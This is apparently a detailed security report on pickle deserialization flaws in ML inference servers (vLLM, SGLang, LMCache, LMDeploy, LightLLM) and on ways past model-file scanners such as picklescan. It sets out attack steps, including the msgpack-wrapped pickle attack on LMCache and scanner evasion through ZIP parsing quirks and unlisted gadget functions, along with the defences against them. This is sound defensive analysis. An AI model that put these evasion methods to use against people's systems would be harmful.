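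vLLM's developers never repaired the vulnerable code, although Oligo describes the flaw as fixed. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), they decided not to because the fix would have been invasive and the older engine, V0, had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using V0 across several machines to keep the network secure. In that setup, the secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker normally has to take over the primary machine first or redirect its traffic. The score of 8.0 reflects that this is harder than sending a message to an open port.

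vLLM had other pickle flaws that are not on Oligo's list. Two of them concern Mooncake, a system for sharing the KV cache between machines, and in both cases the ZeroMQ sockets listened on all network interfaces. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) lists the first as fixed in 0.8.0. Six weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) described another in the same integration, with the maximum score of 10 and a fix in 0.8.5. The first fix evidently missed some of the sockets.

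A third flaw, CVE-2025-47277, affected a different way of moving the cache, also only in the V0 engine. Operators could specify a private address for the service, but PyTorch's networking code listened on every interface. The fix recorded in OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025) makes the service listen only on the chosen address. It did not remove the unsafe deserialization, so the private network still has to be trustworthy.

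### SGLang: one pickle call after another

Users of SGLang got no alerts about Oligo's findings in 2025 because the flaw had no CVE number. According to Oligo, SGLang lists xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud among its users. In March 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security published three more pickle flaws in SGLang. Two, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, let anyone who can reach a ZeroMQ port run code if the operator has turned on image and video generation or a feature that spreads part of the model over several machines. The third, CVE-2026-3989, is in a script that replays crash reports, and requires someone to open a malicious file.

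Researchers at Antiproof independently found CVE-2026-3059 and reported it to SGLang, along with three other flaws, on 10 March. Orca published its account the next day. If two groups find the same flaw at almost the same time, attackers can probably find it too.

CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as the fix for the three flaws Orca reported, in a note last updated on 7 April. It also advises projects to stop using pickle for such messages. When a contributor proposed a patch for these flaws, an SGLang developer replied that the project would have to adopt msgpack or something similar to resolve them fully.

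On 15 May, CERT/CC published a note on the other three flaws that Antiproof had reported. According to Antiproof, the maintainers had not responded and there was no official patch. SGLang had not finished moving away from pickle when another flaw became public on 16 July. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes CVE-2026-14890, in a backup feature for models split across machines. The feature opened a ZeroMQ socket on an external address and unpickled whatever arrived. CERT/CC likens the flaw to two earlier pickle flaws in other parts of SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 and CVE-2026-7304. By then, operators could set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false, but it was true by default. CERT/CC had received no reply from the maintainers and published the note without a patch.

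Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again without a patch and after failing to coordinate with the maintainers. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, let attackers bypass a restricted loader called `SafeUnpickler`. The loader blocked a list of forbidden functions instead of allowing only permitted ones, and the list was incomplete.

CVE-2026-15976 in SGLang combines a network attack with a malicious model file. An attacker can send a request that makes SGLang update its weights from a Hugging Face repository, and the server may then load a pickle with PyTorch's weights-only mode off. Operators have to restrict who can send that request, because the usual advice to load only trusted models doesn't help if a stranger can choose the model. vLLM's CVE-2025-24357 was also a flaw in loading model files.

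### LMCache: from message to unpickling

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing and sharing the KV cache. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the processes that run the model connect to it through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code on this server by sending it one message. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affected every release from 0.3.9, which was then a year old, to 0.5.5, the newest. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fixed version existed.

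LMCache did not simply unpickle every message. It already used msgpack, which would have been safe with only the format's basic types. But msgpack lets a program define extension types, labelled blocks of bytes that the program interprets itself, and LMCache used one of these for pickled objects. An attack therefore takes four steps:

1. The attacker connects to the cache server's port, normally 5555. The server doesn't ask for a password or key.
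2. The attacker sends a msgpack message in which one argument has the extension type for pickled objects.
3. While reading the arguments, the server passes those bytes to `pickle.loads`, which runs any function call they contain.
4. Only then does the server check what type of message it has received.

The server may reject the message in the last step, but by then the code has run. The message contains a pickle inside msgpack, much as Keras stored one inside its JSON configuration. In both cases, a reviewer who looked only at the outer format would have concluded that the software didn't use pickle.

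JFrog scored the flaw at 9.8 for a server that other machines can reach, using the same CVSS values that the Python database gave PyTorch's CVE-2025-32434. One of those values, `UI:N` (no user interaction required), was debatable for a model file but is clearly correct for such a server.

### What operators could do before the fix

By default, LMCache's server listened only on localhost, which other machines cannot reach, so operators who shared a cache between machines had to change the address. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster, set the server to listen on every network interface. Anyone who copied the example was vulnerable to attack from any machine that could reach the port. In the official container images, the server also ran as root, which has full administrative rights inside the container.

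JFrog advised operators to make the port reachable only from the local machine or a trusted cluster network. A firewall reduces the risk, but any machine it allows through, including a compromised worker, can still run code on the cache server. Some operators could also avoid the separate server by running LMCache inside a single vLLM process, where it does not open the port. JFrog gave no method for detecting past attacks on a server.

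### Publishing before a patch exists

The Hacker News does not say why JFrog published before a fix, and LMCache had not issued an advisory by that day. JFrog could have published because a deadline had expired, because it had received no reply, or because others might find the flaw. The day before, a GitHub user had publicly opened six other security reports about LMCache, alleging among other things that strangers could read cached data or run commands. The maintainers had not confirmed any of them.

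The test versions of 0.5.6 still had the pickle flaw on 7 October, but the maintainers had already moved an administrative web server from all interfaces to localhost. By 16 October, when GitHub's advisory appeared, the finished 0.5.6 had removed pickle from the messages. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a copy of that advisory with added analysis, lists a msgpack format restricted to permitted types, example deployments that use localhost, and containers that no longer run as root. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

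Early publication was easier to justify for LMCache than it would have been for a flaw in `torch.load`, because operators could protect themselves without a patch. On a single machine, leaving the address at its default blocked remote attacks entirely, whereas people whose job is to open models from strangers have no equally simple precaution. But attackers could also learn from news reports which port and code to look at, and organisations that share a cache across machines could reduce the risk only by relying on their network for protection.

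Users needed to learn about the address setting quickly, but the advisory that names the PyPI package `lmcache` came nine days after JFrog's disclosure. People who rely on package alerts may have heard nothing until then. OffSeq's entry lists only CWE-306 (missing authentication), so a search for CWE-502 would miss this flaw.

Waiting only nine days might have let operators install the fix on the day they heard of the flaw. But the maintainers may have moved so fast because the flaw was public. Without the dates of JFrog's private contacts, if there were any, outsiders can't tell which is more likely.

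Other inference servers had very different waits in 2026.

| Project | CVE | Public by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | 11 March | CERT/CC listed a fix by 7 April |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | 16 July | No patch at publication |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | 29 July | Fix released on 19 August |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-78147 | 23 August | The issue closed automatically |
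| LightLLM | CVE-2026-90919 | 14 September | No fixed version listed at publication |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | 7 October | Fix available by 16 October |

For SGLang's CVE-2026-14890, the software company Action1 later stated in *CVE-2026-14890* that a patch was available.

### LMDeploy: a server that connects to its attacker

LMDeploy, another server for language models, used `recv_pyobj` to receive messages about freeing cache memory. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the program checked whether each message had the expected type, but only after unpickling it. LMCache made the same ordering mistake.

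The finder described the flaw in a public GitHub issue but at first seemed to get the direction of the connection wrong. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, a later reviewer worked out that the attacker sends an ordinary web request containing a ZeroMQ address, and LMDeploy connects to that address and unpickles what it receives. The reviewer also found that an attacker can't send a pickle directly to the ZeroMQ port.

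The correction matters to anyone relying on a firewall, because blocking incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port would not stop this attack. The server opens the connection, so operators would have to restrict its outgoing connections or the web interface. LMDeploy required a key for web requests only if the operator had set one.

### LightLLM: the next unsafe endpoint

LightLLM receives pickles over WebSocket, a protocol for long-lasting connections. VulnCheck's *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE* describes CVE-2026-26220, a vulnerability in the component coordinating the machines that read prompts and generate answers. The vulnerability let anyone who could connect to that component run code.

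LightLLM's developers had known about its use of pickle for some time. A project collaborator answered an earlier report about ZeroMQ by promising to try to fix it soon, but the issue was still open 11 months later. In July 2025 the project accepted a change that addressed pickle in one file but did not change the WebSocket code. Another researcher published their findings after a private report went unanswered for more than a month.

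CVE-2026-90919 then turned up in a different component, the Config Server. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.2.0 as affected. The server unpickles the first message it receives on one WebSocket address without requiring a login. VulnCheck published the record within half an hour of reserving the CVE number. The record links to a public issue, so delaying publication would have kept little secret.

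The LightLLM and SGLang cases show the limits of fixing pickle calls one at a time. Each patch protects one port, but the developers still have to find every other call and keep new features from adding more. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes the same combination of pickle, ZeroMQ and no login in another project, KTransformers. Replacing pickle throughout takes more work at first because programmers must specify which data each message may contain, but it gives them one rule to enforce when reviewing new code.

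### llama.cpp: no pickle, and a closed issue

llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, is written in C++ and doesn't use pickle for its network messages. It has an optional server that lets one computer send calculations to another. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that rebuilds a tensor from such a message. The function doesn't check the values that specify which operation to perform and with what parameters.

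This vulnerability is closer to PyTorch's CVE-2026-24747 than to ShadowMQ, since the danger comes from values the program should have checked. Moving to a format without function calls, as LMCache did, therefore removes only one kind of risk. llama.cpp's earlier fix for CVE-2026-34159 rejected messages with a missing memory buffer but did not check the operation or its parameters.

The public issue closed automatically for inactivity, which doesn't show whether the maintainers read the report or whether they considered it wrong, unimportant or out of scope. VulDB assigned a CVE anyway. It scored the flaw 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.3 under CVSS 3.1, assuming limited damage, and NVD has marked the record "deferred". A user who sees the closed issue could easily conclude that the flaw had been fixed.

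### No confirmed attacks

There is no confirmed report of attackers using any of these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists the exploitation status of that SGLang flaw as "none", and Action1 knew of no verified attack either. Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max but, as far as its account shows, only on its own test systems.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet by searching for the distinctive bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection begins. It judged that some clearly belonged to inference servers in regular use. But many other programs use ZeroMQ, and an open socket is dangerous in this way only if the program behind it unpickles messages. Operators do leave such ports open, then, but Oligo's count doesn't measure how many servers an attacker could take over.

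The absence of reported attacks is somewhat more informative here than for malicious model files, because an attacker scanning for open ports could find one of VulnCheck's bait servers. But a bait server has to imitate the right software, and many of these sockets are on internal networks, where an attacker would use them to move between machines. An attack also takes only one message, and an operator who doesn't record that traffic couldn't find it afterwards.

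## picklescan: vulnerabilities in the tool that looks for malicious models

picklescan is an open-source program that checks pickle files for dangerous function calls before anyone loads them. Hugging Face runs it on files that users upload, and companies use it to check the models they download. A malicious file that picklescan approves can therefore reach many people who believe that someone has checked it. RadicalNotion.AI's *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* counts 58 CVEs for picklescan since the start of 2025. Most describe attacks that picklescan failed to notice.

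### Reading a pickle without running it

picklescan goes through a pickle's opcodes without executing them. It collects the name of every function or class that the file would import, and compares the names with a list that its developers consider dangerous. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the project's own description, demonstrates this on a test model called "totally-harmless-model", whose pickle imports `eval`. picklescan finds the name on its list and reports an infected file.

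Picklescan usually labels a name that isn't on the list "suspicious", not "dangerous". According to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In picklescan*, which reproduces a vulnerability report, picklescan does not count suspicious names as issues. A file that calls only unlisted functions therefore passes.

This method works only if picklescan finds every name in the file and the list contains every dangerous one. Attackers can hide a name from the scanner, use a dangerous function that isn't on the list, or reach a listed function through one that looks harmless.

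### Files that PyTorch can read and picklescan can't

A scanner has to read a file exactly as the loading library will. picklescan opens ZIP archives with Python's standard `zipfile` module, but PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which tolerates more errors. An attacker can damage an archive so that `zipfile` rejects it but PyTorch still loads the model.

The security company Sonatype reported four picklescan flaws in early 2025, and JFrog reported three more that September. Five of the seven come from differences in how programs read files, as do two flaws published in 2026.

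| CVE | What the attacker changes | What picklescan did | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1889 | Gives a pickle an unusual file extension | Skipped the file | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1944 | Makes a file name in the archive disagree with the archive's directory | Stopped with an error | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | Flips certain bits in the archive's headers | Missed the pickle | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-71325 | Puts a function's name at the very start of the pickle | Miscounted and raised an error | 0.0.27 |
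| CVE-2025-10155 | Gives an ordinary pickle a PyTorch file extension | Tried only its PyTorch reader, then gave up | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Puts a wrong checksum in the archive | Stopped without scanning the contents | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-53875 | Makes the pickle calculate the number that marks an old PyTorch file | Didn't recognise the file type | 1.0.3 |

BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerabilities reported in PickleScan* explains why the extension trick in CVE-2025-10155 worked. picklescan chose its reader by the file's extension, while PyTorch looked at the contents. When picklescan's PyTorch reader failed, it didn't try its ordinary pickle reader.

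In several of these cases, the scan fails rather than reporting the file as clean. Picklescan's exit code is 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds malware and 2 if the scan fails. A download system that blocks only files with code 1 therefore lets a damaged archive through. Accepting only files with code 0 would stop the archive, as long as picklescan returns 2 for the error, but it wouldn't help with CVE-2025-1889, where picklescan never opened the harmful file.

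### Functions missing from the list

A list of the few Python functions that exist mainly to run code or system commands would be short but incomplete, because many other functions pass their arguments to one of these. A profiler, for example, runs code to measure how long it takes. If a pickle calls the profiler with an attacker's code as the argument, the code runs, but the profiler is the only function named in the file. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, call such functions gadgets.

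To complete the list, picklescan's developers would have to find every gadget in Python's standard library and in every package a victim might have installed, then repeat the search with each new release of those packages. The missing entries reported so far come from Python's debugging and profiling tools, its bundled code editor, NumPy's tools for Fortran code, and PyTorch.

Sonatype's remaining report, CVE-2025-1716, described a gap of this type. picklescan did not forbid pip, Python's package installer, so a pickle could use it to fetch and install an attacker's package. JFrog's remaining report, CVE-2025-10157, described how picklescan only matched exact names. When the list contained a whole module, an attacker could still use the module's submodules, which picklescan rated "suspicious".

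The developers were also thinking mainly of attacks that run code. vuln.today's *Picklescan*, a dated list of the CVEs, includes two for attacks that don't need a function that executes commands. In one, a pickle reads a file and sends its contents to a web address, and in the other, a pickle overwrites files.

Other scanners have the same weakness. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, has seven CVEs, according to *trailofbits fickling CVE Vulnerabilities*. One of them, described in GCVE's *CWE-184*, arose because Fickling's list of forbidden imports omitted a module. picklescan's list omitted a function from the same module.

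The report that Fluid Attacks reproduces calls picklescan's approach "fundamentally flawed", because people can find new dangerous functions faster than the developers block them. It recommends an allow-list, so that picklescan would treat every unknown name as dangerous. Fickling already offers an allow-list that checks files as they are loaded, and turning it on takes one added line of code, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

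Liu and colleagues doubt that one allow-list could work for everybody, since libraries need different functions and keep adding new ones. As a compromise, Hugging Face shows users the names that a pickle imports and leaves them to judge the unfamiliar ones. But some dangerous functions have innocent-sounding names, and false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face were false alarms.

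### Hidden calls

A scanner can also miss a function that is on its list. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes pickles that hid a call to `eval` by nesting it under other objects and reaching it with `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. All versions of picklescan up to 1.0.0 missed such calls, and version 1.0.1 fixed this.

CVE-2026-3490, fixed in 1.0.4, was broader and received the maximum score of 10. Python's standard library includes a function that takes a name as text and returns the function with that name. picklescan's list of forbidden functions did not include this lookup function, and picklescan treated the text passed to it as data. A pickle could therefore look up any function on the list and call it without being detected.

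Adding the lookup function to the list stops that attack. But Liu and colleagues found four functions that can stand in for `getattr`, and an attacker needs only one that the developers have overlooked. Kellas and colleagues built two test models, one that used unlisted functions and one that reached forbidden functions indirectly. Both got past two leading scanners.

### Fifty CVEs in 18 days

On 4 July 2026, 16 CVEs for picklescan became public in the same minute. All had 2025 numbers, and all described dangerous functions missing from the blocklist in old versions. For example, version 0.0.30 had already closed the gap described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71342* (2026), and version 0.0.33 had closed the one in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71372* (2026).

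They were the last part of a larger group. vuln.today lists 38 picklescan records numbered between CVE-2025-71339 and CVE-2025-71378, published on seven different days from 21 June. Another 12 had appeared since 17 June, including the two for hidden calls, for a total of 50 in 18 days. The remaining eight of picklescan's 58 CVEs date from 2025: Sonatype's four, JFrog's three, and one for a function that could leak data.

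VulnCheck assigned the CVE numbers. The records from the group in GCVE's *CWE-502* show that it reserved them on 20 June 2026 and credited the people who had reported the flaws. Picklescan's maintainer had already disclosed the flaws in GitHub advisories in August and December 2025. OSV's *GHSA-9xph-j2h6-g47v* (2025) reproduces an advisory from 26 August 2025, and the same flaw became CVE-2025-71360 on 4 July 2026, 312 days later.

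The delay arose because picklescan's maintainer apparently hadn't asked GitHub for CVE numbers. VulnCheck looks for public flaws that never got a number and assigns one itself. Garrity's *Helping Improve and Scale the CVE Ecosystem* explains that the company numbers each flaw by the year it became public, which is why records from 2026 have 2025 numbers. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) counts 837 CVEs from VulnCheck in the first four months of 2026, up from 26 in the same months of 2025. That increase makes a large catch-up batch less surprising, but doesn't explain why VulnCheck got to picklescan in June.

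The new CVE records changed nothing for many users. GitHub had reviewed at least some of the advisories when they came out, so Dependabot could already warn projects that used an old version of picklescan. People whose tools read only CVE data got their first warning in June or July. Anyone who had kept picklescan up to date already had the fixes, though they may have wondered whether 16 new CVEs in a day meant a new wave of attacks.

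The records are also slightly misleading about who is at risk. They classify the flaws as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, but picklescan doesn't deserialize the file. The attacker's code runs later, when someone loads the approved model with another program. An administrator who reads only the category might conclude that scanning a malicious file is dangerous and stop scanning. Sonatype's CVE-2025-1716 is classified more accurately as CWE-184, an incomplete list of forbidden inputs.

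### Does each missed function need its own CVE?

The main argument for separate CVEs is that many organisations ignore flaws that don't have one. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes a similar dispute in March 2026 about OpenClaw, an AI agent whose developers had published more than 200 advisories on GitHub in three weeks. VulnCheck asked to handle 170 that had no CVE. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore supported the request, saying that many groups "disregard anything that isn't a CVE". Most company security tools also rely on CVE numbers, so a flaw with only a GitHub advisory may never appear in them.

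Separate records also show what each version missed. Someone who approved a model with picklescan 0.0.28 can see which functions to look for, or scan the model again with a newer version. Upgrading alone doesn't recheck files that passed an older version's scan.

Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL, asked why anyone needs a CVE number when a documented GitHub advisory exists. One of OpenClaw's maintainers had told VulnCheck that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage". MITRE also objected to the request, saying the procedure was meant for individual vulnerabilities, not a supplier's whole output.

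Another objection to assigning CVEs to picklescan bypasses is that the CVE Program generally excludes bypasses of imperfect detection methods. A scanner that stops scanning when it finds a bad checksum, or misses a call to `eval` that its list forbids, isn't applying its own method correctly, so those flaws still qualify. A dangerous function missing from the list looks more like the kind of imperfection the exclusion covers.

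VulnCheck could argue that the rule's other exception applies, because a list that attackers can always get around is fundamentally ineffective. But that would justify one CVE for the method, not dozens for individual functions. That CVE would also have no fixed version as long as picklescan used such a list, so users would get an alert they couldn't clear, as with the joblib records.

A record for each release would be a better compromise. Sorted by the version that fixed them, the 38 records look like this:

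| Fixed in version | Number of CVEs |
|---|---|
| 0.0.25 | 2 |
| 0.0.28 | 7 |
| 0.0.29 | 11 |
| 0.0.30 | 9 |
| 0.0.33 | 6 |
| 0.0.34 | 2 |
| Not stated by vuln.today | 1 |

If the 37 records had been combined into six, each listing the missing functions, users of CVE-based tools would have received the same advice about upgrading. The original reporters could still have received credit, since a CVE record can name several people.

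None of picklescan's CVEs is in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, although 54 have public attack code, according to RadicalNotion.AI. Even so, Applegate and Kellas cite malicious models found on Hugging Face that cause an error in the scanner but load correctly up to the harmful call. Victims can rarely trace such attacks to a particular CVE, because they see the malicious model but not the gap in the scanner that let it through.

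### Nineteen of 22 loading paths missed

Liu and colleagues wanted to measure how much scanners miss, so they used a code-analysis tool to find which official loading functions in popular machine-learning libraries eventually call Python's pickle loader. They found 22 such loading paths across NumPy, joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, and NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit. The paths differ in how the file wraps the pickle. For example, joblib accepts six kinds of compression, and a NeMo archive can contain a compressed joblib file.

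For each path they made a malicious file with an easily recognised attack, a call to `os.system`. They then scanned the files with four tools: picklescan 0.0.26, Protect AI's open-source ModelScan, Hugging Face's installation of picklescan, and Protect AI's online scanner. All four missed the attack in 19 of the 22 paths (86%). Protect AI's online scanner did best, but it covered only three paths, and not all of those completely.

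The team also looked for files that make a scanner fail while the model still loads. They found nine, seven of which got past every scanner. Six of the nine exploited Python's `zipfile` module, which several scanners use.

To find unlisted functions, the researchers wrote a program that searched Python's standard library, NumPy, SymPy and pandas for functions that pass their arguments to a dangerous one. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote an attack for each candidate, ran it and corrected it if it failed. This produced 104 working functions, and the researchers added 29 by hand. About half of the 133 could run code, and most of the others could read or write files. Protect AI's online scanner missed 89% of the functions, and the other scanners missed nearly all.

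The 89% miss rate follows partly from the definition of a gadget, because Liu and colleagues only counted a function as one if it wasn't on the scanners' lists. The result shows that there are many unlisted functions, but it doesn't measure how many real attacks scanners miss. The tests also included no harmless models, so a scanner that rejected every file would have had a perfect result.

The results for loading paths depend less on definitions, but they don't account for how often people use each path. An ordinary PyTorch archive counts the same as a NeMo archive with a compressed joblib file inside. picklescan 0.0.26 is also long out of date. Later versions fixed the miscounting error in the table above, which Liu and colleagues also describe, and closed many gaps in the list.

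Developers responded to the findings differently. Protect AI updated its online scanner and paid $6,000 in bounties. Keras closed one path in version 3.9.0, while the developers of TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, said theirs was an intentional feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in NeMo but postponed fixing another for a year because it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". Scanners will need to handle that path in the meantime.

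### PickleFuzzer: Python disagrees with itself

Even with a complete list, a scanner can miss malicious code if it misreads the opcodes. Python has no official specification for pickle, only three programs that interpret it. Two load pickles, one written in Python and a faster one in C. The third, `pickletools`, only lists the opcodes, and both picklescan and ModelScan depend on it. If `pickletools` stops at an opcode that the C loader accepts, a scanner can miss everything after it.

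Applegate and Kellas wrote PickleFuzzer to find such disagreements automatically. It generates random but valid pickles, by default with up to 20 opcodes before the final `STOP`, and passes each one to all three programs. It then compares whether they raised an error and what they left in the stack and the memo. The method needs no specification, because any difference means that at least one program is wrong or the format is ambiguous.

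PickleFuzzer found 14 disagreements. Four could help a malicious file get past scanners like those on Hugging Face, and earned a $750 bounty. The researchers reported all 14 to the Python Software Foundation, which by publication had released fixes for six that users get by upgrading Python rather than picklescan.

The test leaves out malformed pickles, although some that break off partway have already appeared on Hugging Face. It also covers only Python's own programs, so it would not find differences in how `zipfile` and PyTorch read an archive. As with any random test, finding no more disagreements wouldn't prove that none exist.

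### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of list. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to work out which classes its models contain and which functions are needed to restore them. It then replaces Python's pickle loader with one that permits only those classes and functions. A model made with flair can use the functions that flair needs, but not those of another library.

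The PickleBall paper tests its tool on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for the test. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, adding about 2.6% to loading time. PyTorch's weights-only mode loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

About 51 harmless models still failed to load, and their users would have to extend the list or turn the protection off. PickleBall blocked all 84 attacks, but even if these were a random sample of all attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%. They weren't a random sample, and attackers had no reason to design them to evade PickleBall. Attacks that combine permitted functions also remain possible.

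### SafePickle: a trained classifier

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, uses a machine-learning classifier instead of a list. It calculates what share of a file's opcodes is of each type, and the classifier compares these shares with those of known harmless and malicious files. If 20 of a pickle's 1,000 opcodes are `REDUCE`, for example, the value for `REDUCE` is 2%. The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face and labelled them by hand, 79 of them as malicious.

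SafePickle reports its results as F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a tool catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. SafePickle scored 90.0% on its own dataset, while four existing scanners scored between 7.2% and 62.8%. On PickleBall's dataset, SafePickle scored 81.2% and PickleBall scored 76.1%.

SafePickle's higher F1 score doesn't make it the safer tool, because F1 treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. PickleBall missed no attacks, so only false alarms lowered its score. With 84 attacks stopped and 51 harmless models blocked, its F1 is 2 × 84 / (2 × 84 + 51), or about 76.7%, close to the reported figure. A classifier that missed 15 of the 84 attacks and raised 17 false alarms would score 81.2%. Someone who opens files from strangers would probably prefer PickleBall's extra false alarms to the missed attacks.

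Ohayon and colleagues criticise PickleBall for being hard to set up, since it needs a separate policy for each library and, they say, harmless models to check it against. This is a disadvantage for a site like Hugging Face, which hosts models from many libraries. They also argue that scanning is safer than restricted loading, because a scanner never executes the file. But people scan a file so they can load it afterwards. If the scanner misses an attack and they use Python's normal loader, the attack runs without restriction.

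SafePickle also correctly identified nine evasive files from Liu and colleagues' study. Nine files can't represent 22 loading paths and 133 functions, and these were not designed to deceive a classifier. Adding one harmful `REDUCE` to the pickle with 1,000 opcodes would raise the share of `REDUCE` opcodes only from 2.0% to 2.1%, so the classifier might have to rely on other traces of the attack. SafePickle gets its opcodes from `pickletools`, so a disagreement like those PickleFuzzer found could also hide part of a file from it.

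## Why fixed versions reach projects slowly

A fixed release protects a machine only once it is installed there, which can be months or years after the release comes out. Some users never hear of the fix. Others want to upgrade but can't, because another package in the same project needs the old version.

### Transformers downloads after the fix

Pluto Security used PyPI's public download counts to track which versions of Transformers people installed after Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that let a model's configuration run code from another repository. The fix came out in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. Weekly downloads of fixed releases overtook those of vulnerable ones on 5 April, 32 days after the fix. Vulnerable releases had peaked at 13.7 million downloads in one week in early February. Nearly three months after the fix, they were still downloaded 7 to 8 million times a week,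 about 23% of all Transformers downloads.

Some of the other 77% were releases older than 4.56.0, the first with the flaw, rather than fixed ones. People who were many months behind were therefore safer from this flaw than people who kept up. While the flaw existed, only about 35% of Transformers downloads were of vulnerable versions, so most of the rest must have been of earlier ones.

Pluto Security blames the slow decline on the lack of an advisory, which is plausible, but the download figures can't confirm it. The CVE appeared 81 days after the fix, so nearly all of the measured decline took place before users could have received a warning. Measuring how much a warning speeds up upgrades would require comparing the decline before and after the CVE, but Pluto Security published its figures only 11 days after the CVE appeared.

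Downloads are also a poor measure of how many machines are at risk, because PyPI counts each time a program fetches a file. A project that reinstalls its packages for each of its 40 automated test runs a day downloads Transformers 280 times a week, even if nobody there uses the library to load a stranger's model. A server that installed version 4.57.6 in January and has kept running it since adds nothing to the count in May. One download may end up in a container image that runs on hundreds of machines. The share of vulnerable machines could therefore be well above or below 23%.

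### Studies of update delay

Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, measured delay from packages' stated requirements rather than from downloads. For each published package, they worked out which version of every dependency those requirements would install at each point in the package's history. They then added up the time during which that version had a vulnerability and a fixed version already existed. The average was 436 days for PyPI, 962 days for npm (JavaScript packages) and 366 days for Cargo (Rust packages).

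The PyPI average comes from 4,930 packages, all of which spent at least a day in this state, so it doesn't describe Python packages in general. Delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 days. Abandoned packages probably raise the average, because their requirements never change.

A smaller study, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the source code of 52 open language models, 33 of which had a file listing the packages they need. In 25 of the 33 files (76%), at least one requirement allowed a version with a known vulnerability. The worst results were for the Transformers library, where 18 of the 22 requirements allowed a vulnerable version.

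Exact pins in these files allowed a vulnerable version 19.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for looser ranges. This doesn't mean pins are safer, because the study counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. Someone who installs from `transformers>=4.28` today would normally get the newest release, even though that range counts as vulnerable, whereas everyone who installs from a vulnerable pin gets the vulnerable version.

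Liu, Hu and colleagues found that half of the version updates in security-related changes came within 11 days of the fixed release. This is much shorter than 436 days, but it covers only updates that maintainers made. Only 9 of the 52 repositories contained any security-related change that the maintainers had accepted.

The same study found that 68.9% of the vulnerabilities in these packages already had a fix when they became public. In most cases, users could therefore have upgraded as soon as they heard of the flaw.

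### Debian's fixed and unfixed releases

Debian keeps a public record of each vulnerability in each of its releases. A Debian release normally stays on one version of PyTorch for years, and Debian's developers add selected fixes to that version. In December 2026, Debian listed the status of the two flaws in weights-only mode, CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747, as follows.

| Debian release | PyTorch version | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
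|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (bullseye) | 1.7.1 | Fixed | Postponed |
| 12 (bookworm) | 1.13.1 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 13 (trixie) | 2.6.0 | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| Testing and unstable (forky, sid) | 2.14.1 | Fixed | Fixed |

Debian 13 has the fix for the 2025 flaw because it shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0. Debian 12 does not have the fix, and Debian's security team plans no separate update because Debian considers the flaw minor there. Debian 11 is older but did get a fix. In *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4389-1*, Leidert (2025) announced that fix on behalf of the team that maintains Debian's old releases. The announcement came on 1 December 2025, 227 days after the CVE was published.

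On paper, someone who upgraded from Debian 11 to Debian 12 therefore moved from a fixed PyTorch to a vulnerable one. The Debian 11 fix is also puzzling, because PyTorch 1.7.1, the version in Debian 11, came out before weights-only mode existed. Debian 12 has the unfixed version, 1.13.1, which introduced the mode.

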